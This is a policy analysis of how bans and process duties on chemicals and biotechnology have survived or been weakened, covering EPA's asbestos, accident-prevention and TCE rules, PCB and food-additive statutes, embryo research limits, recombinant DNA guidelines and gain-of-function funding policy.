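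Subject matter alone cannot explain which rules survive, because both versions of the Texas bill addressed discrimination and legislators still replaced a duty with a ban. They may have wanted a law they could describe as tough without imposing costs on firms that mean no harm, and a ban on intentional discrimination does that better than a shorter impact assessment. The form of the rule therefore affected what they were willing to write, but the ban protects people from less than the duty would have.

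## US chemical rules: the asbestos ban and the accident-prevention programme

In March 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted two rules on dangerous chemicals. One banned the remaining industrial uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American manufacturers could legally use. The other gave refineries and chemical plants new duties, such as studying safer technologies and hiring outside auditors, to help prevent explosions and toxic leaks. The Trump administration moved to weaken both rules within months of taking office in 2025. By early December 2026 the ban was unchanged, while EPA had proposed to drop most of the new duties.

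This comparison holds more factors constant than the ones between states or between EU laws. EPA wrote both rules in the same month, the same administration reviewed them, and the agency could change either without a vote in Congress. But the rules differ in cost, in the number of firms they affect and in the statutes behind them.

### The plan to reopen the asbestos ban

The ban covers chrysotile in brake blocks, gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. Deadlines vary by use, and the last phase-out ends in 2037 (Borst, 2026, *Chemical company drops challenge to EPA asbestos ban*). The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

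In June 2025 EPA told the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing challenges to the asbestos ban, that parts of the rule might go "beyond what is necessary to eliminate the unreasonable risk". The agency suggested that workplace protections might be enough, which would in effect replace part of the ban with a process duty. It planned to spend about 30 months writing new rules.

Asbestos campaigners protested, and EPA dropped its plan to rewrite the ban three weeks later (Borst, 2025, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*). Lynn Dekleva, the official who told the court about the plan, had previously worked for the American Chemistry Council, one of the trade groups suing over the ban. Linda Reinstein, who heads the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, guessed that EPA had disliked the public reaction (Phillis and St. John, 2025, *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite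 asbestos ban*).

EPA gave a different reason. It said the Biden administration had protected chemical workers too little, and that it would reconsider which workers should have interim protection when they replace asbestos gaskets. So the agency responded to the outcry by keeping the ban and suggesting it might widen a process duty. It had not done so by November 2026, when Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, still listed unprotected gasket workers among the gaps in the rule.

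The episode fits the theory of blame avoidance well. EPA itself had linked asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year, which made any retreat from the ban easy to attack. This was so even though most of those people were probably exposed decades ago and the ban cannot help them.

### How the ban survived in court

Three sets of challengers remained. Chemical trade groups wanted the court to strike down the parts of the ban that affect chlorine and chemical production. The United Steelworkers union wanted protection for more workers during the phase-out. Health groups and firefighters wanted EPA to ban more types and uses of asbestos.

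Olin, one of three US companies still using asbestos in manufacturing, left the case in May 2026. It said it preferred to focus on its request to EPA for a two-year extension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026). The company had been developing ways to make chlorine without asbestos. Its chief executive called its agreement with Reinstein's group a "rare and credible opportunity" to settle the issue.

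The other challengers argued their case on 1 June. On 19 November the court dismissed every petition because no challenger had proved standing, which requires a concrete injury that a court can remedy. The judges had raised standing themselves a few days before the hearing, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). The trade groups had given it barely a sentence in their opening brief, and the record did not show which companies belonged to which group. The union described thousands of exposed workers but named none of them. The judges found the firefighters' evidence of a higher cancer risk too vague.

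The judges never considered whether EPA had justified the ban. Olin would probably have found standing much easier to prove because the rule directly regulates it, so the ban may have survived partly because Olin withdrew from the case.

The asbestos ban could also have been struck down. On 15 September a different panel of the same court struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, because of legal errors and insufficient evidence (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*), and the ruling removed both the bans and the controls. The asbestos judges noted that their colleagues had struck down "a similar EPA rule" but declined to discuss what that meant for later cases.

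### An accident rule that changes with the president

Congress ordered the accident-prevention programme in 1990, in amendments to the Clean Air Act, and EPA issued the main regulations in 1996. A plant that holds more than a set amount of a listed toxic or flammable substance must work out its worst-case accident, review past accidents, run prevention and emergency programmes, and send EPA a summary. These core duties are still in place, but EPA's additions since 2017 have fared worse.

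| Date | President | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Obama | Added safer-technology analysis, third-party audits, root-cause investigations and public information |
| June 2017 | Trump | Delayed the rule for 20 months |
| December 2019 | Trump | Rescinded all the major prevention additions and the public information rules |
| March 2024 | Biden | Restored many of the additions and expanded workers' role in safety |
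| February 2026 | Trump | Proposed to rescind or narrow most of the 2024 additions |

According to EPA, an industry coalition petitioned against the 2017 rule on 28 February, about six weeks after publication. In *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018), a federal appeals court overturned EPA's 20-month delay of the rule but confirmed that the agency could rewrite the requirements if it gave adequate reasons. EPA rewrote them in 2019. The new version still required a public meeting after an accident, but only if the accident affected people or property outside the plant, according to EPA's *Final Risk Management Program (RMP) Reconsideration Rule*.

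Most of the 2017 provisions never took effect, according to EPA's page on its latest proposal, *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule*. The 2024 rule gave plants until May 2027 to complete their safer-technology analyses. EPA has therefore written this duty into its regulations twice, but no plant has yet had to carry it out.

The 2026 proposal would end the analysis for existing plants and keep it only for some newly built processes. EPA would either drop the third-party audits it added in 2024 or require one only after a plant has had two accidents in five years. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts 14 subjects in the proposal and about 31,000 public comments. In late September the proposal was not yet final, and the environmental law group Earthjustice was still campaigning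 against it. Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year.

### What the accident rule costs and what accidents cost

EPA estimates that its proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the text of the proposal, breaks the sum down. At a 3% discount rate, the largest yearly savings would be:

| Duty | Saving, $ million a year |
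|---|---|
| Putting safer technology in place | 168.7 |
| Studying whether it is practicable | 27.0 |
| First analysis of the options | 18.5 |
| Giving information to the public | 12.7 |
| Employee participation plans | 11.0 |
| Third-party audits | 1.9 to 7.5 |

About 70% of the net savings would come from safety measures that plants would no longer have to install, so it would be misleading to call this a cut in paperwork. A refinery that uses hydrogen fluoride, for instance, might have had to change its process or equipment, which costs far more than writing a report.

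Cost doesn't explain every cut. EPA also proposes to stop requiring plants to record why they rejected certain safety recommendations, which would save only about $130,000 a year nationwide. Cost doesn't explain the European Commission's attempt to abolish registration under the AI Act either.

EPA mainly argues that no specific data show that some of these requirements have reduced or would reduce accidents. In 2019 it also cited a trend of fewer significant accidents. Such data are difficult to provide for the 2024 duties, because EPA proposes to remove them before they could produce any.

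Opponents point out that plants in the programme have reported more than 2,800 accidents since 2004, which killed 113 people and forced about 764,000 to evacuate or shelter, according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. The group puts property damage at $6.74 billion, or a little over $300 million a year. Counting property damage alone, the 2024 duties would have to prevent roughly three-quarters of it to cover their cost. Including deaths, injuries and lost work would lower that share considerably, but EPA's doubts about the benefits have some basis.

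### Three companies and thousands of plants

The two rules faced different opposition. Only three companies still used asbestos in manufacturing, and at least one of them was preparing to stop. The accident programme covers refineries, water utilities, food manufacturers, farm suppliers and many others. EPA counts 2,257 small private firms that its proposal might affect and expects them to save an average of $87,400 each over ten years.

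Under James Q. Wilson's categories, we would expect the opposite result, because an industry with few firms and a lot to lose should fight hardest. But lawsuits and substitutes had already driven asbestos almost entirely out of the American economy, which seems to have mattered more. This is the selection explanation again, since EPA issued the 2024 ban when it would cost nearly everyone little. Olin's change of side resembles that of the CFC makers who came to endorse the Montreal Protocol, although Olin still wants two more years.

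The form of the rules probably made some difference. EPA could trim the accident rule in 14 places and present most of the changes as technical. Its attempt to loosen the asbestos ban came across as a plan to let companies keep using asbestos, which is how the Associated Press described it. But the word "asbestos" must have drawn much of the attention, since a proposal to relax a ban on an obscure solvent would have attracted less.

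### Trichloroethylene, a ban and its exceptions

A third EPA rule combines a ban with conditions on exempted uses, so the two can be compared within a single text. In December 2024 the agency banned trichloroethylene (TCE), a cancer-causing solvent, with most uses to end by September 2025. It allowed several industrial uses to continue for longer if companies limited their workers' exposure. One of these uses is making the thin plastic sheets that separate the parts of a battery.

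Several parties sued, and a court suspended the whole rule. In March 2025 the court let most of the rule take effect but kept the conditions on exempted uses on hold, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. EPA then postponed those conditions to June 2025, then to August, November and February 2026. In May 2026 it extended the postponement until the lawsuits end (EPA, 2026).

According to EPA's *Update on the Status of TSCA Risk Management Rule for TCE* (2025), the postponements apply only to the exempted uses. The ban on most other uses is in force. As with the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition, the exception took effect before the conditions that were supposed to justify it. A battery-sheet factory, for example, can keep using TCE even though its workers do not yet have the protection EPA designed for them.

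EPA delayed parts of the ban. It extended one compliance date because of "critical national security and energy implications", and it says it also moved the ban on putting some TCE waste into wastewater from September 2025 to December 2026. These delays were for particular users, whereas the conditions on exempted uses have been on hold from the start.

The manufacturers' lawsuit makes it harder to distinguish the ban from the duty. Battery-sheet makers argue that the workplace conditions are impracticable and "function as a total ban", according to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists. If they are right, EPA postponed a ban on them by postponing the duty. The companies that won exemptions were also those that found TCE hardest to replace, so the postponed conditions fell on the users with the most to lose. The explanation based on legal form predicts this result, but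 the difference in cost could also have produced it.

EPA wants to go further and rewrite the exemptions. It asked the Third Circuit, which is hearing the case, to pause proceedings while it did so, but the court refused in February 2026, according to the *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

Other process duties have also slipped:

- In July 2026 EPA delayed worker-protection deadlines for two more chemicals, which gave companies longer to install air monitoring and safety devices, as Borst (2026), in *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*, reports.
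- In October it moved the deadline for plans to deal with hazardous spills into rivers from June 2027 to June 2030. It estimated the savings for industry but gave no comparable estimate of the lost benefits, according to Waters (2026), in *Hazardous Spill Planning*.
- It postponed reporting on PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals, until January 2027 at the latest, and reporting of health and safety studies on 16 substances until May 2027.

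Bans can face deregulatory pressure too. EPA planned to amend two 2024 rules that contain bans, one on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, and the other on carbon tetrachloride. The lawsuit over the perchloroethylene rule has been on hold since March 2025, and the agency does not expect to finish changing that rule until 2027.

### The asbestos ban of 1989

The 2024 rule was EPA's second attempt to ban asbestos. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned almost all asbestos products in stages under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives, depending on how it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

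The Fifth Circuit struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The statute then required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The judges held that EPA had compared a complete ban with doing nothing, without first showing that each milder measure, such as warning labels or controlled use, was inadequate.

The rule fared worse in that court because it was a ban, which was by definition the most burdensome choice. EPA could easily have defended a labelling duty as the least burdensome one. The agency made little use of its power to restrict existing chemicals for the next 25 years.

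Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. It told EPA to judge whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and then to regulate as far as necessary to remove that risk. This change made the 2024 asbestos ban possible, 35 years after the earlier one. But opponents can still argue that a ban goes further than "necessary", and EPA used that argument in June 2025 when it suggested that workplace protection might be enough.

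### PCBs and food additives

Congress left asbestos to EPA in the 1976 act, but in the same act it wrote a ban on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily chemicals that manufacturers used in electrical equipment. The act prohibited making PCBs from 1979. It still allowed their use in sealed equipment, other uses that EPA found safe enough, and exemptions of up to a year at a time.

The ban on PCBs is still law almost fifty years later. EPA did not have to prove that PCBs were dangerous, compare alternatives or persuade a court that labelling would not be enough. When it tried to soften the ban by treating a wide range of equipment as sealed and exempting low concentrations, an appeals court ruled in 1980 that the evidence did not support either step. In the asbestos case, by contrast, a court weakened the rule by striking down part of it.

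The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in May 2026 on decaBDE, a flame retardant. The 2016 amendments require EPA to restrict certain persistent, toxic substances, and the court held that EPA could not decline to regulate some sources of decaBDE because exposure was low. It sent the rule back to the agency, as Beveridge & Diamond report.

But PCBs were easy to ban. Monsanto, the main American producer, had already stopped making them by 1977, so few companies had a reason to seek repeal. The Delaney Clause of 1958 is a harder case. Under it, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The clause applies regardless of dose, so an additive is illegal even if the rats that developed tumours ate a thousand times the amount people do.

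The clause has survived for 68 years, though with a growing number of exceptions:

- From the start it did not cover ingredients that experts generally recognised as safe, or those that the government had approved before 1958.
- In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogenic drugs in animal feed if inspectors could find no residue in the meat.
- In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin, the only artificial sweetener then on sale, after tests on rats. Dieters and diabetics objected, and Congress blocked the ban within months. It required a warning label instead, and repealed the label in 2000.
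- In 1996 Congress moved pesticide residues out of the clause and under a new test, "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

Saccharin is the clearest example of a ban that fell because of the losses it would impose. Millions of consumers opposed it because they could see what they would lose. The ban was replaced by a label, which was a disclosure duty, and that did not last either.

The pesticide exception came about because the ban was rigid. EPA had tried to ignore negligible risks, but in 1992 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the clause did not allow this. The agency could do no more for farmers and pesticide companies, so they turned to Congress, which changed the law without a dissenting vote. Environmental groups also supported the change, partly because it set stricter limits to protect children.

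The FDA must still apply the clause where Congress has made no exception. In January 2025 it withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a food dye that causes cancer in male rats, while stating that the dye does not cause cancer in people in the same way. An agency free to weigh costs and benefits might have kept the approval in place.

### Ban or statute

The cases sort more neatly by who wrote the rule than by what kind of rule it is.

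| | Congress wrote it | An agency wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | The PCB ban (1976) and the Delaney Clause (1958) remain law, with exceptions | Courts struck down the bans on asbestos (1989) and methylene chloride (2024); those on asbestos (2024) and most uses of TCE (2024) stand |
| **Process duty** | Plants must still have accident-prevention plans (1990) | EPA rescinded most of its 2017 accident duties and proposes to cut those of 2024; it postponed its TCE workplace conditions and spill plans |

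In the first column, a ban and a process duty have both lasted for decades. EPA's rules of both kinds did worse because they are easier to undo. A new president can appoint a new head of EPA, who can propose to rescind a rule and finish within a single term. Repealing a statute takes majorities in both houses of Congress, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. EPA's additions to the accident programme have changed with each change of party in the White House since 2017, while the plan that Congress required in 1990 has not.

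Whether a rule is a ban or a duty still seems to make some difference among EPA's own rules. Courts removed the two bans that fell, at the request of industry, while the administration itself cut or delayed the duties. It tried to reopen the asbestos ban but gave up. This is some evidence that bans hold up better than duties when a government wants fewer rules, but it comes from a handful of rules, and EPA has not finished revising the others.

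The advantage of a statute also depends on how readily the legislature will change it. Legislators in Colorado and the EU rewrote their AI acts quickly once they had a proposal in front of them. The PCB ban survived partly because Congress seldom agrees on changes to it. When Congress does agree, as it did on saccharin, it can set aside a statutory ban faster than EPA could rewrite a rule.

The form of a rule may also matter indirectly, by affecting how much of it Congress writes into the statute. Congress can write a ban in a few paragraphs that leave little for others to decide, as it did for PCBs. A duty to study safer technology needs definitions, thresholds, deadlines and a list of covered plants, which legislators normally leave to an agency. In the Clean Air Act, Congress required accident-prevention plans and let EPA decide most of what they contain. The outline of a process duty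 therefore tends to be in a statute, and its demanding parts in regulations that the next administration can rewrite. It is easier to put the whole of a ban in the statute, where the agency cannot change it.

That protection is available for asbestos as well. Beveridge & Diamond note that by mid-2026 members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban its remaining uses. If it passed, neither a new head of EPA nor a court that doubted EPA's evidence could undo the ban. But Congress could also make EPA's chemical rules harder to write. Committees in both houses had drafted significant changes to the Toxic Substances Control Act, to go with a renewal of the fees that help pay for EPA's work on chemicals.

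## Biotechnology: embryo research, genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens

Governments have regulated biotechnology with both bans and process duties for about fifty years, so some of the rules have outlasted several changes of government and large changes in the science. Most of these rules bind researchers, and many are conditions on public funding. A scientist who breaks such a condition can lose grants, but a company without grants can often ignore it.

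### Two budget clauses that expire every year

Since 1996 the law that funds the US health department has included the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which forbids spending federal money on creating human embryos for research, or on research that destroys them or knowingly puts them at risk. CBN's *This Key Barrier to Experimenting on America's Youngest Humans*, an opinion piece in favour of the amendment, points out that Congresses and presidents of both parties have renewed it every year.

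A clause like this lapses with the budget unless Congress repeats it. But each year's bill is usually based on the text of the last one, so the clause stays unless somebody takes it out. Anyone who tries starts an argument about embryos in a bill that Congress has to pass to keep the government running.

In March 2009 President Obama lifted President George W. Bush's limits on federal funding for stem-cell research. The same week he signed a spending law that renewed the Dickey-Wicker clause, according to BNA Medical Research Law & Policy Report's *Congressional Activity on hESC Research*. Both restrictions came from the same moral objection to destroying embryos, but a president could end Bush's limits alone, while only Congress could drop the clause.

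The clause also lasted because officials read it narrowly. Scientists destroy an embryo to start a line of stem cells, but the cells then multiply in the laboratory for years. The government held that the clause barred funding for the destruction but not for later work on the cells. Opponents sued and won at first, but an appeals court sided with the government two to one. It noted that Congress had renewed the clause every year knowing that the government funded such research, as Drug Discovery News' *Embryonic stem cell research* reported. A university can therefore use a federal grant to study an existing line but needs other money to derive a new one. Under a broader reading, stem-cell researchers and patient groups would have had a much stronger reason to campaign against the clause.

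A newer clause bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application for a trial that involves deliberately creating or altering a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman, proposed it in 2015, and it has been in the FDA's spending bill since fiscal 2016, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Because American trials need the FDA's permission, the clause in effect bans such trials, including privately funded ones.

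In May 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of the next year's bill. Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?* recounts that the full committee put it back two weeks later by bipartisan agreement. Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* reports that the committee did so by voice vote. About six months earlier, a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, to worldwide condemnation.

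The committee faced a nearly direct choice between a ban and a process duty. According to Scientific American, scientists and ethicists who wanted to drop the clause argued that the FDA would then review each request, as it does for other new therapies. Aderholt answered that editing embryos still had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences". BioCentury's *House committee votes to reinstate human germline gene editing ban* (2019) reported that several Democrats said they supported the ban reluctantly and asked for a study of mitochondrial replacement, a technique for preventing some inherited diseases.

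Those reluctant votes fit the theory of blame avoidance. Opponents could have described a vote for FDA review as a vote for gene-edited babies, even if the FDA would have refused every application. The clause also affected few American companies, because few were ready to run such a trial. *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, from the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, called the clause "modest but meaningful protection" when Congress first considered it.

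### A limit that scientists could not reach

Since 1990, British law has forbidden growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The limit applies earlier if the embryo develops a primitive streak, the line of cells that marks the start of the body plan. Many other countries have copied the rule, which came from a 1984 report by a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. She wanted a number that was easy to enforce, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14".

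The 14-day limit on embryo research became burdensome only after it passed, so choosing carefully which bans to enact cannot easily protect it. For most of its history the limit had little practical effect, because nobody could keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days (Greely, 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). By 2022 several groups had reached 12 or 13 days. Laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, according to a June 2026 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body.

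Pressure to change the limit began once it restricted someone. In 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates embryo research in Britain, recommended extending it to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended 30 days, which would let scientists study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes. The Council expects benefits such as fewer miscarriages and better fertility treatment.

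The HFEA acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research, while others want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before going further. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts the promised benefits. She points out that the scientists who promise them have the most to gain, and that earlier claims about stem-cell cures now seem exaggerated. She also wonders whether the 14-day limit was ever a moral constraint, since it had "little if any effect" when Parliament agreed it.

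If Smajdor is right, the limit lasted because it placed no burden on scientists, which supports the selection explanation. Parliament has not yet changed the limit, but it is unclear whether it will survive now that it does burden them. It may be easier to loosen than most bans because it is set as a number. Legislators who would never legalise unlimited embryo research can extend the limit from 14 to 30 days, much as they raise a reporting threshold.

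The proposed reform would keep a ban and add a process duty beneath it. Scientists who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a time limit for each project, which the HFEA would write into their licence and monitor. Britain's specialist regulation is as old as the 14-day limit, so both a ban and a process duty have survived there for 36 years. The Nuffield Council is now relying on the licence to make a looser ban acceptable. Greely would instead tie the limit to what research needs, allowing work through the first four or five weeks, when embryos from miscarriages and abortions are hardest to obtain.

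Scientists can now build models of early embryos from stem cells, without fertilising an egg, and British embryo law does not cover them. Australian authorities interpreted their law as covering such models, which effectively halted the research there, according to the Nuffield Council's briefing. Interpretation can therefore widen a broad ban on embryo research, just as it narrowed the American funding clause. The council wants Parliament to state that the models are not embryos, ban anyone from implanting them for reproduction, and set up a testing scheme with flexible oversight for everything else.

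### Recombinant DNA: prohibitions that became reviews

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In 1974 a panel of scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 150 researchers met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to match safety precautions to the suspected risk of each experiment.

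The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They took effect at once for NIH's own laboratories and those it funded (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily. The guidelines forbade some experiments, including the deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment. They allowed others under physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment, meaning the use of microbes that survive poorly outside the laboratory.

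Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a history written for Congress, traces how NIH relaxed them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Revised guidelines, with a procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | Lighter containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory bacterium used in about 80% of studies; many of these needed only a notice to a local committee |
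| November 1980 | Lighter containment for more host organisms |
| July 1981 | Work with *E. coli* K-12 and a few other hosts exempted |
| April 1982 | Outright prohibitions gone; prior review required for certain experiments |

The main reason was evidence of safety. By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes, and NIH had set up a programme to measure the risks directly. The evidence came from experiments that the guidelines allowed. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, wrote in his memoir that the rules agreed at Asilomar had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". A ban can stop the research that would show whether the ban is needed, whereas a process duty that takes effect produces data about itself. EPA's safer-technology duties for chemical plants never ran long enough to produce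 such data.

Impatient scientists also put pressure on the guidelines. In April 1981 the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore proposed turning them into a voluntary code with no penalties. Some of the organisers of Asilomar, who had called for caution seven years earlier, supported such changes, according to the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who sat on NIH's recombinant DNA committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. In December the committee published a version that dropped the prohibitions and only advised scientists against giving organisms new toxin genes or drug resistance. Susan Gottesman, who had chaired a working group on the guidelines, offered an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. The committee chose her version by 17 votes to 3.

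So the bans disappeared and the process duty stayed, which is the reverse of the pattern in the AI Act.

Commercial interest probably played a smaller part. In June 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms, and companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were preparing to manufacture with recombinant DNA. But the guidelines did not bind private firms, which submitted their plans to the NIH committee voluntarily. They had less to gain from abolition than academics, whose grants depended on compliance. NIH penalised Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, for trying to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation in 1980. After an investigation, it cut his current grant funding and made new grants harder to get for three years.

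The guidelines were also easier to change because Congress had never written them into law. Members introduced several bills in 1977, one of which would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until the government had assessed the risks, but none reached a vote of either house. If Congress had passed that moratorium, scientists would have needed a second act to lift it. Even without a statute, the 1976 guidelines were awkward to revise. Walters recalls that they contained no procedure for amending them, so proposing a change could look like a violation. NIH finally revised them in 1978, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most.

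The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's objection that it was a conflict of interest for NIH to both fund the research and regulate it. That arrangement has lasted, and the NIH guidelines are still in force after fifty years, though NIH proposed to replace them in August 2026.

The draft policy would extend the duty to more research but ease some of its requirements. It would cover all biohazards in the laboratory, including natural disease agents, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). A laboratory that studies salmonella without altering its genes would come under the policy for the first time. But a single member of the local safety committee could approve the work, which the current guidelines do not allow. The policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants.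 Institutions would no longer report minor accidents to the agency, but would have to post every incident report on a public website, according to a comparison table from NIH (2026). Public comments closed on 19 October.

Selection and cost cannot fully explain this history, because the bans passed even though scientists wanted to do the prohibited experiments. The bans passed because the scientists themselves asked for restraint while the danger was unknown, and they lapsed when the same scientists changed their minds.

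### Pathogen research: paused, reviewed and stopped again

Some virologists make viruses more infectious or more harmful to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape. The US government has regulated this "gain-of-function" research four different ways in twelve years.

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause was meant to be temporary, and in December 2017 the government lifted it and began to review risky proposals case by case. In 2024 it adopted a wider review policy, due to start on 6 May 2025, and institutions with federal funding prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to end funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research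 Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The 120 days passed without a new policy, Reason (2025) reported in September.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of causing one. The outcomes include making a disease agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The policy also forbids funding for life sciences research in certain foreign countries or abroad by certain institutions and people. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that officials moved away from lists of regulated pathogens towards judging consequences.

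This ban is accompanied by a process duty. If research "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes, a new independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. For example, a team might want to grow a bird flu virus in the presence of a drug to see whether it becomes resistant. The experiment could fall under the ban if resistance is the aim. If resistance is only a possible side effect, the team might get funding after review, provided it changes the experiment to prevent resistance.

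The paperwork is heavy for a government that has cut other rules:

- Lead scientists must state in writing, for every federal life sciences proposal, whether it might be dangerous gain-of-function research.
- Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must set up a review committee of at least five experts, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year.
- The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that no such risk exists.
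- Scientists who find that their work may meet the definition must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The Trump administration chose a ban and dropped the 2024 review policy because it thought the policy too weak. When Trump signed the order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said there was "always a danger" of a leak that would cause a pandemic. The burden of compliance on researchers seems to have mattered little in the decision.

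The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are broad and that stopping the work would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted investment in safer facilities and training instead. The ban is less strict than its title suggests. A footnote allows officials to weigh potential medical benefits against the harm, and the policy leaves out most purely computational research, including the design of new organisms on a computer. It does not apply to laboratories that use only private money, and the government concedes that stopping their work would require legislation.

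The older, broader stop has stayed in place because the review process is missing. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, projects flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had issued its own requirements. The review board was due by mid-October and the guidance by mid-November. Late standards under the EU AI Act let firms carry on without safeguards, whereas delay here prolongs the ban, because funding the activity stays illegal until the paperwork is ready. Legislators who want a process duty to start on time could copy this arrangement by forbidding the activity until the review system exists.

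Officials have meanwhile added a narrower ban. In October 2026, NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction that researchers consider at odds with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

All of these are executive policies, and each of the last three presidents has rewritten them, some more than once. A later administration could turn the present ban back into a review without asking Congress. Even under the current text, the board could approve more projects by reading the definition narrowly.

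### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits its members from developing biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In the 1990s the members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets, and the talks collapsed.

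The ban remains in force and no member has left, whereas several European countries have recently quit the landmine treaty. It has survived largely because of shared revulsion at the weapons and doubts about their military use. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining, so the convention passes the tests of repeal, postponement and narrowing but fails badly on enforcement. The protocol was a process duty, but it never became law, so its failure does not show that such duties die more easily once adopted.

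The convention is also why NIH's guidelines never banned using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons. NIH's committee considered adding such a prohibition in June 1982 but decided that the convention already covered it. Anyone who compared only the 1976 and 1982 guidelines would see prohibitions removed and none added.

### How much a few chosen cases can prove

Seven of the bans in these histories are old enough to judge. Four of them, the two budget clauses, the 14-day limit and the weapons convention, are still in force, while NIH's prohibited experiments, the 2014 pause and Bush's limits on stem-cell funding no longer are. If these seven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate would run from about 18% to 90%.

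The seven cases are far from a random sample. Historians write about rules that caused arguments, and a ban that an agency quietly dropped after two years leaves few traces. The cases also differ in ways that make a simple count misleading. The Dickey-Wicker clause limits only public money, the 14-day limit binds every laboratory in Britain, and the 2014 pause was meant to be temporary.

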